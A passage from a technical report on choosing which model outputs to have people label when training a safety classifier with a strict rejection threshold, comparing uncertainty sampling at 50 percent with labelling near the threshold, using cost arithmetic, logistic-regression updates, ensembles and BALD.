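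An overly strict threshold also raises expected cost. If the costs are still 99 and 1 but t is 0.001, the system rejects an output scored at 0.005 at an expected cost of 0.995, when accepting it would have an expected cost of 0.495. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a change in the relative costs of errors as a shift in the threshold applied to the same scores. This shift requires no new training data, so an operator with calibrated scores should correct the threshold before using V to choose labels. Otherwise, people will review outputs that the system could have handled correctly with a different threshold.

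### Active learning that counts the cost of decisions

*Selective Supervision* (Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu, 2007) builds an active-learning method on the same principle. It defines the value of a label as the fall in the total expected cost of errors, minus the cost of obtaining the label. For each unlabelled example, the method works out how the classifier would change if the label were positive or negative. It adds up the expected cost of errors over all the examples in each case, then weights the two totals by the current probabilities of the two labels. It selects the example with the highest value and can stop when no value is positive. Unlike V, this value includes the effect of a label on other examples.

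Kapoor and colleagues measure the expected cost of an unlabelled example as (C_miss + C_reject) × p × (1 − p), rather than as the smaller of the two costs. This is what errors would cost if the system called an output unsafe at random with probability p instead of applying a threshold. With costs of 99 and 1, the formula gives 0.99 at p = 0.01, the same as V, but 25 at p = 0.5, where V is 0.5. It peaks at p = 0.5 whatever the costs are. A safety team that used it would greatly overstate the expected cost of errors on outputs near 50 percent.

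The experiment used 207 voicemail messages that one person had received over eight months. Each label cost one cent per second of audio, and each classification error cost $10. The classifier started with one message from each class and added 20 chosen by value. In deciding whether the caller was personally close to the recipient, it averaged 72.9 percent accuracy at a total cost of about $519, compared with 67.8 percent and $635 with random selection. The method gave no significant gain in recognising urgent messages. Kapoor and colleagues also report significant gains over uncertainty sampling, but only with the threshold at 50 percent, because both kinds of error cost the same. They illustrated unequal costs, which move the threshold, only on artificial data.

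Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007), in *Decision-Centric Active Learning of Binary-Outcome Models*, tested a threshold far from 50 percent. They used records of a charity's mailings, which cost 68 cents each. About 5 percent of recipients donated, and the average gift was $15. If a person's gift would likely be $15, writing to them pays off when their chance of donating is above about 4.5 percent, and this threshold falls as the likely gift rises.

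Saar-Tsechansky and Provost's method, Goal-Oriented Active Learning (GOAL), picks people at random but favours those whose estimated chance of donating is close to their own threshold, t. The chance of selection is proportional to 1 / (|p − t| + 0.001), where p is now the estimated probability of a donation. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost argue that decisions near the threshold are more likely to be wrong and need less new evidence to change. They also point out that an inaccurate estimate does no harm if it is on the correct side of the threshold, so labels used to improve it are wasted.

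GOAL raised profits by 1.5 percent after about 600 additional responses, while a method that tries to make the probability estimates as accurate as possible needed more than 3,500 to do the same. All the methods tested started with the same 2,000 responses and added ten at a time. GOAL's probability estimates were worse on average but led to better decisions. This is good evidence that the labels that most improve a classifier's scores are not always the ones that most improve its decisions.

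The experiment is weaker evidence against labelling at 50 percent. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost tried uncertainty sampling only with a different kind of model, which predicted directly whether a mailing would be profitable. A score of 0.5 from that model means doubt about whether to send the letter, not a 50 percent chance of a donation. They therefore didn't test any version of the commenter's rule.

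GOAL also treats distances above and below the threshold equally, so it ranks outputs differently from V. At t = 0.01, GOAL would be about nine times as likely to pick an output at 0.001 as one at 0.1. Under V, labeling the output at 0.1 is worth about nine times as much as labeling the one at 0.001. GOAL's ranking makes sense if labels shift scores only a little, and V's ranking makes sense if labels completely settle whether an output is unsafe.

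Choosing which examples to label by their effect on decisions can also distort the training set. Using bridge sensor data, Hughes and colleagues selected inspections by expected value and found that decisions improved at first but later got worse. The chosen examples no longer resembled the data as a whole, and their original classifier depended on accurately modeling how the data in each class were distributed. Classifiers that learned only to tell the classes apart were much less affected. Safety classifiers are usually of that kind, though the bridge results are only indirect evidence of how they would behave.

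### The same output seldom comes back

V cannot exceed C_reject, because an operator in doubt can reject the output instead of paying somebody to read it. For Redwood's filter, C_reject is little more than the cost of another draw, while a label takes a person's time. If each label affected only its own output, Redwood would have had no reason to buy any. A chatbot's operator may think that avoiding one wrongful refusal is worth the price of a label, but the user will not wait for somebody to write it. In either case, the label helps only if the same output appears again after the label arrives, which seldom happens.

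In practice, then, a label's effect on similar outputs has to justify the work of labeling, and V leaves that effect out. *Large Classification-Risk-Optional Label Acquisition* (2026) likewise argues that uncertainty about one example does not by itself determine how its label will affect the future decision boundary.

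## How a label changes the scores of other outputs

A label on one output can change another output's score only through the weights, which the classifier uses to score both. Logistic regression shows how this works, and much of the arithmetic also applies to neural classifiers, because they commonly end in a logistic regression on features that their earlier layers compute.

Logistic regression describes each output by a list of numbers x, its features. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds w · x that the output is unsafe, then converts the log-odds to a probability p. Let y be 1 if people label the output unsafe and 0 if they label it safe. One step of training on that label changes the weights from w to

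w + η × (y − p) × x,

where η is the step size. For any other output, with features x′, the log-odds change by

η × (y − p) × (x · x′).

The last factor measures how much the features of the two outputs overlap. If every feature is either present (1) or absent (0), it equals the number of features that both outputs have. Picking outputs by score controls only y − p, the gap between the label and the prediction.

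If the scores are calibrated, an output with score p is unsafe with probability p. An unsafe label differs from the score by 1 − p and a safe label by p, so the average gap is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02 at p = 0.01. For outputs with equally large features, a label at 50 percent therefore moves the weights about 25 times as far, on average, as a label at 1 percent.

Labels at p = 0.01 vary widely in how far they move the weights. Of every 100, about 99 move the weights by 0.01 and one moves them by 0.99, nearly twice as far as any label at 0.5. In a batch of 1,000, the 10 unsafe labels push the weights by a total of 9.9 in one direction, and the 990 safe labels push them by 9.9 in the other. If all these outputs have the same features, the pushes cancel. The weights change lastingly only where harm is more or less common than the scores predict.

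### A large update can miss the threshold

An example injury filter has a threshold of t = 0.01, or log-odds of about −4.6. Its classifier starts every sentence at −6.7 and checks for two features: a weapon, and a hint at an outcome that the sentence does not describe. A hint adds 2.0, so a sentence with only a hint has log-odds of −4.7. This gives p = 0.009, just under the threshold, so the filter accepts the sentence. In this example, the step size is 1 and the starting value stays fixed.

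If mentioning a weapon adds 6.7 to the logit, sentences with a weapon and no hint score 0.5. Labelling one of them changes the weapon weight by 0.5 but doesn't change the hint weight, so the hint-only sentence stays at 0.009 no matter how many of these sentences people label.

If a weapon adds only 4.7, sentences with both features score 0.5, and each label on one of these sentences also moves the hint weight by 0.5. The table compares both cases with labelling another hint-only sentence.

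| Sentence labelled | Its score | Hint-only score after an "unsafe" label | Hint-only score after a "safe" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon only | 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Weapon and hint | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.0055 |
| Hint only | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.0089 |

When the uncertain sentences contain hints, a label at 0.5 moves the hint weight about 28 times as far, on average, as a label just below the threshold. The commenter who favoured 50 percent was hoping for this situation. When the uncertain sentences contain no hints, a label at 0.5 is useless for the sentences that the system barely accepts.

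A label can also change a weight without correcting it. If a sentence has both features and the weapon caused the injury, an "unsafe" label still raises the hint weight, because the update adjusts every feature that is present. Labels on sentences where the features occur separately eventually correct this. Logistic regression also gives a hint the same weight with or without a weapon. If a hint beside a weapon usually means an injury and a hint elsewhere usually means a joke, labels on sentences scored at 0.5 will make the scores of hint-only sentences less accurate.

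*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives a more extreme two-feature problem. In one region the true probability is exactly 0.5, so a learner that always labels uncertain examples can spend its whole budget there and label nothing in the other region. An algorithm that can abstain on examples it cannot predict better than chance avoids this problem.

### What labels reveal about shared weights

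Labelling at 0.5 has a large advantage in favourable cases. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) uses the Fisher information, the standard measure of how much a label reveals about the weights of a logistic regression. It is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, again a factor of 25.

Suppose a shared weight is wrong, so that the true odds of harm are 1.5 times what the classifier estimates. Among 1,000 outputs scored at 0.5, people would find about 600 unsafe instead of 500, which is more than six standard deviations from the prediction. Among 1,000 scored at 0.01, they would find about 15 instead of 10, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Labeling outputs scored at 0.5 therefore makes a shared error much easier to detect, but it will not reveal an error confined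 to outputs near the threshold.

Mussmann and Liang use the same measure to derive that, if the final classifier has error rate e, random sampling needs between 1/(4e) and 1/(2e) times as many labels as uncertainty sampling to do as well. At an error rate of 5 percent, that is 5 to 10 times as many. Random sampling mostly labels examples whose class is already clear. The result holds for large numbers of labels and assumes, among other things, that the best logistic model is calibrated and that the data are symmetric about the boundary.

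Their derivation ignores how steeply the log-odds change with distance from the boundary. The steepness doesn't matter for a system that decides at 0.5, because it doesn't affect which side an output is on. It does matter when t = 0.01, though Mussmann and Liang do not draw this inference. Suppose the log-odds truly fall by 1 for each unit of distance from the 0.5 boundary, but the classifier has learned a fall of 1.15. The classifier then places the 0.01 threshold 4.0 units away instead of 4.6, and accepts outputs with a true risk of up to 1.8 percent. Labels at exactly 0.5 cannot reveal this error, but labels at various distances, including those near t, can.

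The factor of 25 also doesn't account for the effect of earlier labels. Developers usually retrain on all their labels instead of taking one gradient step, and the change in the weights is then roughly the new label's gradient multiplied by the inverse of the training loss's curvature. A weight therefore changes little if earlier labels already determine it closely, but it can change a lot if few earlier outputs had its feature. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) uses this relation to calculate how much the weights would change if a developer deleted one training example. The change tends to be largest for examples near the 0.5 boundary, though most examples have small or moderate influence and a few have much more. Because the paper measures changes in the weights, it doesn't show which labels would improve decisions at another threshold.

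### Why labels near the boundary reduce errors

The zero-one loss counts each wrong decision as 1 and each right one as 0. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no decision on the training examples, so this loss is flat and gives training no slope to follow. Developers therefore train on a smoother substitute, such as the log loss that produces the update above. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) showed that when the labeled examples are chosen near the boundary, training on the substitute follows the slope of a slightly smoothed zero-one loss.

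In their version of uncertainty sampling, people first label a random seed set. The algorithm then goes through a stream of examples, requests labels only for those within a narrow band around p = 0.5, and retrains after each label. The proof compares two directions in which the weights could move:

1. Take the error rate over everything the generator might write, and change the weights slightly. Only outputs at the boundary switch sides. Moving an unsafe output to the rejected side removes an error, moving a safe one there adds an error, and the two count equally.
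2. Take the training updates from labels at the boundary. Both labels leave a gap of 0.5, so an unsafe output pushes the weights towards rejection exactly as hard as a safe one pushes them towards acceptance.

On average, updates from boundary labels therefore move the classifier in the direction that reduces the error rate fastest. Updates from randomly sampled labels move it towards lower log loss on average, which can lead to a different classifier. "Preconditioned" means that the updates are multiplied by the inverse curvature, which changes their direction but still reduces the error rate on average.

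The theorem requires a band that is symmetric around the boundary, scores that vary smoothly, and a training loss that is exactly linear near the boundary. Log loss is slightly curved there, but the resulting approximation error vanishes quickly as the band narrows. To prove that retraining moves the model in a direction that reduces its expected error rate, Mussmann and Liang also need a convex (bowl-shaped) training loss and a fairly strong penalty on large weights. They suggest a seed set that grows at least as fast as the two-thirds power of the labelling budget, so that this penalty does not dominate. The losses of deep networks are not convex, so the result is only a guide for them.

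Even when every condition holds, training may settle on a classifier that no small change would improve, although a very different one would be better. Mussmann and Liang constructed data with four clusters, on which training can settle on any of four classifiers, with error rates of about 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. Uncertainty sampling reached any of the four, depending on which two examples formed the seed set. Random sampling reached an error rate of about 20 percent. On real data, larger seed sets made the outcome less variable.

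The theorem may also explain why, in Lewis and Gale's experiment, a small sample chosen by uncertainty sampling often trained a better classifier than the full set. Training on the full set minimises the substitute loss, while uncertainty sampling comes closer to minimising errors.

### Moving the boundary to t

Mussmann and Liang count all errors equally, so their boundary is at 0.5. Their proof appears to extend to other thresholds, but they do not extend it themselves, and the steps below are an inference from their proof.

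A developer may want to minimize the total cost of errors instead of the error rate. If the system rejects at t, a small change in the weights affects the decision only for outputs near t. Newly rejecting an unsafe output lowers the total cost by C_miss, and newly rejecting a safe one raises it by C_reject. If t comes from the cost formula, the ratio of C_miss to C_reject is (1 − t) to t. In training with log loss, the gaps at p = t have the same ratio, since an unsafe label leaves a gap of 1 − t and a safe label leaves a gap of t. Labels from a narrow band around t therefore push the weights, on average, in the direction that reduces the total cost fastest, and the developer does not have to build the costs into training.

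Suppose people label 1,000 similar outputs at p = 0.01 and find 15 unsafe. The unsafe labels push towards rejection by 15 × 0.99, or 14.85, and the safe ones push back by 985 × 0.01, or 9.85, so the net push is 5 towards rejection. Rejecting is also the better decision if C_miss = 99 and C_reject = 1, because rejecting all 1,000 would avoid a loss of 1,485 from missed unsafe outputs and add a loss of 985 from rejected safe ones.

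By the same argument, training on labels at 0.5 should reduce the number of errors that a system deciding at 0.5 would make. It may also reduce the total loss from errors at t if the same weights matter in both places, but the argument doesn't guarantee this. The extension therefore explains what the reply to the commenter did not, which is why labels near the threshold are useful for training as well as for finding misses.

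The weights move in the right direction only on average. A batch of 1,000 outputs at p = 0.01 contains about 10 unsafe ones, give or take 3, so a few labels determine the direction. The band also has to be narrow, because the gap left by a safe label grows fourfold between p = 0.005 and p = 0.02, so the gaps match the costs only approximately. A one-sided band from 0.005 to 0.01 should behave like a two-sided band around a slightly stricter threshold, so this doesn't rule out Shlegeris's version.

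All of this assumes that the developer gives safe and unsafe examples equal weight in training. *StateComp* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should compress their records of past work, derives what happens otherwise. If unsafe examples have weight w₁ and safe ones have weight w₀, the best threshold on the new scores is

w₁ × C_reject / (w₁ × C_reject + w₀ × C_miss).

So a developer who weights unsafe examples 99 times as heavily, to match a cost ratio of 99, should set the threshold at 0.5. Uncertainty sampling and two-sided threshold-region sampling are then the same rule again. Repeating unsafe examples also raises scores. If Redwood's fivefold repetition applied to every injurious example, an output with a true 1 percent risk would score about 0.048. To label outputs near 50 percent or near the threshold, a developer therefore needs to know how the training data were weighted.

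The right width for the band depends on how much the scores might still change, as in the toy model with epsilon. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) adds that the benefit of concentrating on cases near a decision boundary depends on how many such cases there are. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) turns a similar idea into an algorithm called COAL. It keeps a range of predictors that fit the past data well and queries the cost of a decision only if that decision could still have the lowest cost. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be to label an output only when some classifiers that fit the data well score it above t and others score it below. The band would then shrink as labels accumulated.

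### What a band leaves out

When a rule gives each output a chance of being labelled, the average update from an output is its ordinary update multiplied by that chance. *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss* (Liu and Li, 2023) showed that, for common rules, this amounts to training on a different loss, called the equivalent loss. If the rule labels every output whose score falls inside a band and none outside it, the equivalent loss is log loss inside the band and a constant outside.

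An unsafe output outside the band therefore has no effect on training, however wrong its score is. Softer rules reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the chance of labelling is proportional to entropy and reaches 100 percent at p = 0.5, an unsafe output at p = 0.001 has a 1.1 percent chance of being labelled. Its label would differ from its score by 0.999, but multiplying by that chance gives an average push of about 0.011, compared with 0.5 for an output at p = 0.5. Liu and Li point out that this combination of large gradients and rare labels can make the equivalent loss non-convex even when the original loss is convex, which also helps explain why training can get stuck.

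If every output has some chance of being labelled, the best score for any one kind of output, considered alone, is still its true frequency of harm. The sampling rule matters because a classifier with limited capacity cannot fit every kind of output at once, and the rule determines which kinds it fits well. For a deployed system with a decision threshold of t = 0.01, accurate scores near t are more useful than accurate scores near 0.5, as long as the classifier does not become badly wrong elsewhere.

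Labels from a band can also mislead a classifier when it has more features than labels. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang, 2023) studies data in which one feature determines the class and many others are irrelevant. Examples near the boundary differ little in the feature that matters but a lot in the others. With few labels, the classifier separates these examples largely by irrelevant features, and then makes errors on examples farther from the boundary. The paper proves that random sampling does better than sampling near the boundary under these conditions, even if every label is correct and the true boundary is known. Its experiments showed the same pattern.

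The proof assumes equal numbers of each class and a boundary at 0.5, but a strict threshold could make the problem worse. Few of the outputs labelled near it are unsafe, and a classifier with thousands of features can easily learn something irrelevant that those few have in common. Earlier labels from a wider range of outputs would reduce this risk.

Recent theory also suggests that the nearest examples may not always be the best ones to label. Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026), in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, derived the rule that most reduces a linear classifier's error at each step, given a fixed labelling budget. The rule skips both the farthest and the nearest examples. Their training method updates the weights only after a mistake, by an amount that grows with the example's distance on the wrong side, so an example right at the boundary hardly changes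 the weights. This reason does not carry over directly to log loss, where the predicted probability at the boundary still differs from the label by 0.5. When Cui and colleagues instead penalized every label and every mistake made along the way, the step-by-step rule was to label the nearest examples, in a band that narrowed over time. For two-layer networks, they found that a simple band around the final score can be suboptimal.

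### Near-copies in a narrow band

A generator often produces many versions of the same sentence, especially in answer to the same prompt. These versions have nearly the same features, so the classifier gives them nearly the same score. If one falls inside a narrow band, most of the others do too, and a rule that selects outputs only by score may fill a labeling batch with them.

Suppose a batch contains 100 outputs at p = 0.01. If they are unrelated, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is unsafe. If they are all copies of one sentence, they share a label, and the chance is 1 percent. The expected number of unsafe outputs is one in both cases, but the developer learns no more from labeling all 100 copies than from labeling one.

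Retraining after every label would do less to prevent repeated selection of copies of the same output at a strict threshold than at 0.5. If the first copy labeled has a score of 0.5, its label differs from that score by 0.5, so retraining may move the remaining copies' scores well away from 0.5. A "safe" label on an output scored 0.01 differs from the score by only 0.01, so the copies are likely to stay in the band, where the rule can select them again.

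The simplest remedy is to group similar outputs and label one from each group. *A Lagrangian Duality Approach to Active Learning* (2022) tested this on photographs, adding copies of each image to the pool and labelling 200 images at a time. Selecting by entropy alone was very sensitive to the copies, because it chose copies of the same image together. Taking one image from each cluster was more robust, but much of that advantage disappeared when the method took several from each.

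BADGE, a method from *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019), compares outputs by the updates they would cause. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labelling, explains that BADGE computes each example's gradient in the final layer as though the classifier's most likely label were correct. The gradient's length reflects uncertainty, and its direction reflects which weights would change. BADGE then builds the batch one example at a time, favouring examples whose gradients are far from the gradients of those already chosen. In the 2019 experiments, picking the examples the classifier was least confident about gave the longest gradients, but some batches had almost no variety, and many of those coincided with poor accuracy.

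BADGE needs some adaptation for a threshold of 0.01. It computes gradients using the most likely label, which is "safe" near that threshold, so the gradients there are about a fiftieth as long as those at 0.5. If BADGE searched the whole pool, it would select few outputs near the threshold. A developer could first restrict the search to the band around the threshold. Computing each gradient as though the label were "unsafe" would also help, because the gap between score and label would then be close to 1 throughout the band and the choice would depend mainly on the features.

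Other methods build variety into the score itself. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) chooses a batch so that uncertain examples throughout the pool have a similar labelled example. The method accepts any non-negative measure of uncertainty, so a developer could use closeness to the decision threshold, t. *k-Volume* (2026) describes sampling in which examples in denser regions are less likely to be selected, so a sentence with 500 near-copies would not crowd out a sentence with none.

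With these remedies, the developer can still choose only among the outputs in the band. If the band has too few distinct outputs, the developer has to draw more from the generator or widen the band. Widening it downwards adds new kinds of accepted output, but the developer then finds fewer misses per label.

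## Uncertainty in the model and ambiguity in the output

The commenter who favoured labelling at 50 percent claimed that the uncertainty is in the model, not in the world. If so, labels can remove it. But if careful readers would disagree about an output, its score should stay near 50 percent however many labels the developer collects.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) calls uncertainty epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric when more knowledge would not remove it. It quotes the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or may have a best estimate of 20 percent but doubt it because they have little data. In this report's terms, the first case is label ambiguity and the second is model uncertainty.

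Whether a score of 0.5 comes from uncertainty in the model or ambiguity in the output is important when deciding what to label. It may not matter to somebody who has to act immediately, because a filter with t = 0.01 rejects the output in either case.

### Two sentences that both score 0.5

Suppose a developer trains eight injury classifiers on the same labels, each from different random starting weights, and uses their average as the system's score. Machine-learning researchers call such a group an ensemble. Two sentences have an average score of 0.5:

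- "He went down hard." All eight members say 0.5. Some readers picture an injury and others a clumsy fall, and past labels on similar sentences were evenly divided.
- "She gave him a Glasgow smile." Four members say 0 and four say 1. The phrase means a cut from the corners of the mouth towards the ears, so anybody who knows it will call the sentence injurious. Four members have connected the phrase with knives, and the other four treat it as a kind of smile.

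Either label carries 1 bit of surprise for both sentences, so uncertainty sampling treats them as equally good choices. But the developer learns more about which member is right from labeling the Glasgow smile sentence. If the developer starts out thinking each of the eight members is equally likely to be right, there are log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. An "unsafe" label on the Glasgow smile sentence rules out four members and leaves 2 bits, so the developer gains 1 bit of information. A label on "He went down hard" provides no information about which member is right, because every member gave both answers a 50 percent chance.

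Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned this calculation into a rule called BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. For an ensemble, the BALD score of an output is

H(average of the members' scores) − average of H(each member's score),

where H is the entropy formula from earlier. For the Glasgow smile, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and for "He went down hard" it is 1 − 1 = 0. As *BatchBALD* (2019) explains, the score is high only if each member is confident and the members contradict each other, which happens when the existing labels can be explained in many ways. BALD is a graded version of the older disagreement algorithm that Lewis and Gale set aside.

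Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with choosing by entropy on artificial data that had a block of randomly labelled points on the decision boundary. Entropy did poorly there because it did not distinguish noise in the labels from the model's uncertainty. On artificial data without noise, the two rules were equivalent. Entropy also did as well as BALD on many of the real datasets, which suggested to them that those datasets contained little noise. Across all their classification experiments, BALD needed fewer labels on average than every other method to reach the same accuracy.

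An output's BALD score cannot exceed its entropy, so at p = 0.01 it is at most 0.08 bits. It reaches that maximum if one ensemble member in a hundred predicts 1 and the rest predict 0. An output at p = 0.5 scores only 0.03 bits if half of the members predict 0.4 and half predict 0.6. So when most of the uncertainty at 0.5 comes from label ambiguity, some outputs near a strict threshold are more informative than those at 0.5.

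### When the two contours merge

If labellers always agree, the choice between labelling at t and labelling at 0.5 may eventually stop mattering. Consider a classifier with a single feature x, such as how explicitly a sentence describes harm, and log-odds of b × (x − c). The score is 0.5 at x = c, and the slope b determines how quickly it rises. A score of 0.01 corresponds to log-odds of about −4.6, so it occurs 4.6/b units below c. The points where the classifier gives these two scores are 2.3 units apart when b = 2 and 0.23 units apart when b = 20. If the generator writes 100 sentences per unit of x, 230 sentences fall between the points in the first case and 23 in the second.

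If every sentence above some value of x is unsafe and every sentence below it is safe, a steeper curve always fits the labels better, so the slope b keeps rising until training ends or a penalty on large weights stops it. The contours then converge on the same point, and developers who label near either one read almost the same sentences. A given percentage error in the slope also moves the contours less. If a classifier learns a slope 15 percent too steep, as in an earlier example, it misplaces the 1 percent contour by 0.3 units at b = 2 but by only 0.03 at b = 20.

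If labellers disagree about borderline sentences, the share who answer "unsafe" rises gradually with x, and b settles at a value that matches the rise. The contours then stay apart however many labels are added. The same thing happens if labellers agree perfectly but the classifier cannot represent the distinction they make. For example, if labellers read a whole story but the classifier reads only its last sentence, the training data would contain identical sentences with different labels. Removing this uncertainty would require giving the classifier more context rather than collecting more labels.

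Labelling at 0.5 also brings the contours together faster when labels are a fixed function of the feature. Suppose the cut-off between safe and unsafe is equally likely to be anywhere within some range, so the score rises evenly from 0 to 1 across it. A label at 0.5 halves the range, and ten such labels narrow it to about a thousandth. A label at 0.01 usually removes a hundredth of the range, so the same narrowing takes roughly 120 labels. With t = 0.01, the system rejects nearly everything in the range, and narrowing the range reduces both false rejections and misses. This is the commenter's best case, even though the threshold is far from 50 percent.

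The halving depends on labels near the cut-off being reliable. *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* studies how to find a cut-off from noisy labels. Earlier theory had proved that choosing which examples to label can beat random sampling if the noise is bounded, meaning that labels are right more often than wrong by some fixed margin, even next to the cut-off. The noise is unbounded if labels get closer to a coin toss as examples approach the cut-off. The paper suggests that unbounded noise may be the most common case in practice, and notes that no earlier theory showed whether choosing examples helped in that case.

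Careless labelling can be worse for a strict threshold than ambiguity. If labellers mark 1 in 100 plainly harmless sentences as unsafe, a classifier that accurately predicts their labels will give every sentence a score of at least 0.01, and a system with t = 0.01 will reject everything. Thresholds near 0.2 percent, like those of Ziegler and colleagues, could be true probabilities of an "injurious" label only if labellers made that mistake on fewer than about 1 in 500 harmless completions.

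### How often labellers disagree

Data on how often people disagree about outputs that a classifier scores near 0.5 would make the commenter's claim easier to judge. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected similar data in *Paved with True Intents*, but on prompts instead of model outputs. They trained an ensemble of three classifiers on part of a public safety dataset and used it to score the rest. Six students then labelled prompts with an average score between 0.35 and 0.65.

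More than one student labelled 225 of the prompts. Their agreement on whether a prompt was safe or harmful, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55. Kappa is 1 if labellers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, so these students disagreed 45 percent as often as they would have by chance. Kappa would have been close to 1 if all the doubt had been in the model, and close to 0 if every prompt had been so ambiguous that the students could only guess. By this measure, the commenter's claim was about half right for these prompts.

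The students' answers on a finer four-point scale also show that much of the uncertainty came from the ensemble rather than ambiguity in the prompts. In about 40 percent of the pairs of answers, both students called the prompt completely safe or both called it completely harmful. Some of the remaining disagreement may have come from haste, since the median label took 57 seconds. However, Ferrao and colleagues removed 11 percent of the annotations, mostly because a student had flagged the prompt as nonsensical, repeated or too unclear to label. The kappa therefore leaves out some of the most ambiguous cases.

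Labels from this band still improved a classifier. The students disagreed with the dataset's original labels on 27.5 percent of the prompts, and training on the same prompts with the students' labels raised the average F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.) The gain is small, and without a comparison to prompts from elsewhere in the score range, it does not show that those in the middle were the best ones to label.

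For *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark covering 13 language settings, ten people judged whether each item in a sample broke a stated rule. Their individual answers matched the benchmark's labels 88.1 percent of the time for its simplest queries. The published averages imply a match of about 73 percent for model responses written to lie near the edge of a rule. A language model produced the labels, so some mismatches may come from its errors rather than from ambiguity.

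*IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of human annotators in South Asian languages and found less agreement on tricky or ambiguous prompts (kappa 0.56) than on harmful instructions (kappa 0.71). Labels can also vary a good deal in datasets that don't focus on borderline cases. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had several language models label BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and found that any two of them disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the samples. It argues that people would probably disagree more, but did not measure that.

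Some of this ambiguity comes from the written definition of harm. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, with rulings on cases such as criticism of a public figure's work. They had six language models label real chatbot conversations using either a short paragraph or the long definition. The long definition reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57.

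People gained less from the long definitions. Three human raters given the full text disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 test conversations for non-violent crime, 43 for harassment and 23 for hate speech. Three language models given the same text disagreed on 84, 38 and 14 respectively. Berlin and Swanda found that people often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, or reacted to violent wording without applying the definition. Their results suggest that a developer who finds labellers split over many outputs scored at 0.5 should check the definition before paying for more labels. One ruling, for example that "went down hard" counts as an injury, could settle every similar sentence.

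A developer can estimate the ambiguity in any band by having two people independently label a few hundred outputs from it. Near a strict threshold, rechecking the outputs labelled "unsafe" also takes little work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs at p = 0.01 are unsafe, and labellers catch all 10 but also wrongly flag 0.5 percent of the safe ones. They will flag about 15 outputs, a third of them wrongly, and a second person has to reread only those 15. At p = 0.5, the second person would have to reread about 500.

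### Labelling where the decision is in doubt

One rule, the equivalent of COAL for a safety classifier, is to label an output if the ensemble members disagree about which side of t it belongs on. With t = 0.01, the rule selects the Glasgow smile sentence, which four members would accept and four would reject, but not "He went down hard," which all eight would reject.

BALD agrees with this rule on the two sentences but not in general, because its formula does not contain t. Houlsby and colleagues consider this omission a strength, since a developer may not know the costs of errors in advance or may want a classifier for several purposes, but it can be a weakness when the threshold is known. In the table, the two halves of an ensemble give different scores to a group of similar outputs. The last column gives the expected reduction in error cost per output if the developer learned which half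 was right, with C_miss = 99 and C_reject = 1.

| Scores from the two halves | Average | BALD (bits per label) | Saving per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.002 and 0.03 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.40 |

BALD gives an output that one model scores 0.3 and another scores 0.7 about eleven times the value it gives an output scored 0.002 and 0.03. But the system should reject the first output whether its true risk is 30 or 70 percent, so learning which is right wouldn't change the decision. For the second output, the right decision depends on whether the risk is 0.2 or 3 percent.

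But answering that question takes many labels. Finding out which half is right takes 1 bit of information, and each label supplies about 0.011 bits, so the developer needs more than 90 labels to be sure. For the outputs scored 0 and 1, a single label settles the question and saves slightly more on each output. An output scored 0.5 entirely because of model uncertainty can therefore be a much better choice than an output near the threshold. The commenter's rule fails when a score of 0.5 comes from ambiguity, or from a disagreement in which no score is as low as t.

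Statisticians have studied a close relative of this rule under the name level-set estimation. The aim is to find where an unknown quantity exceeds a limit, using as few measurements as possible. Testing wells against a legal limit for lead is a problem of this kind. In 2005, Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, proposed a score called the straddle:

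1.96 × (standard deviation of the estimate) − (distance from the estimate to the threshold).

If the estimate's error follows a bell curve, a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The straddle is therefore positive when the interval contains the threshold, and largest when the interval extends far beyond it.

On the log-odds scale, the threshold t = 0.01 is −4.6. Suppose an output has p = 0.001, or log-odds of −6.9, and the members' log-odds have a standard deviation of 2. The output is 2.3 from the threshold, so its straddle is 1.96 × 2 − 2.3 = 1.6. An output at p = 0.009 is only 0.1 from the threshold, but if the members nearly agree, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its straddle is about 0.3. The rule ranks the output at 0.001 first for labeling, although Shlegeris's advice would rank it last. An output at 0.5 needs a standard deviation above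 2.3 to have a positive straddle.

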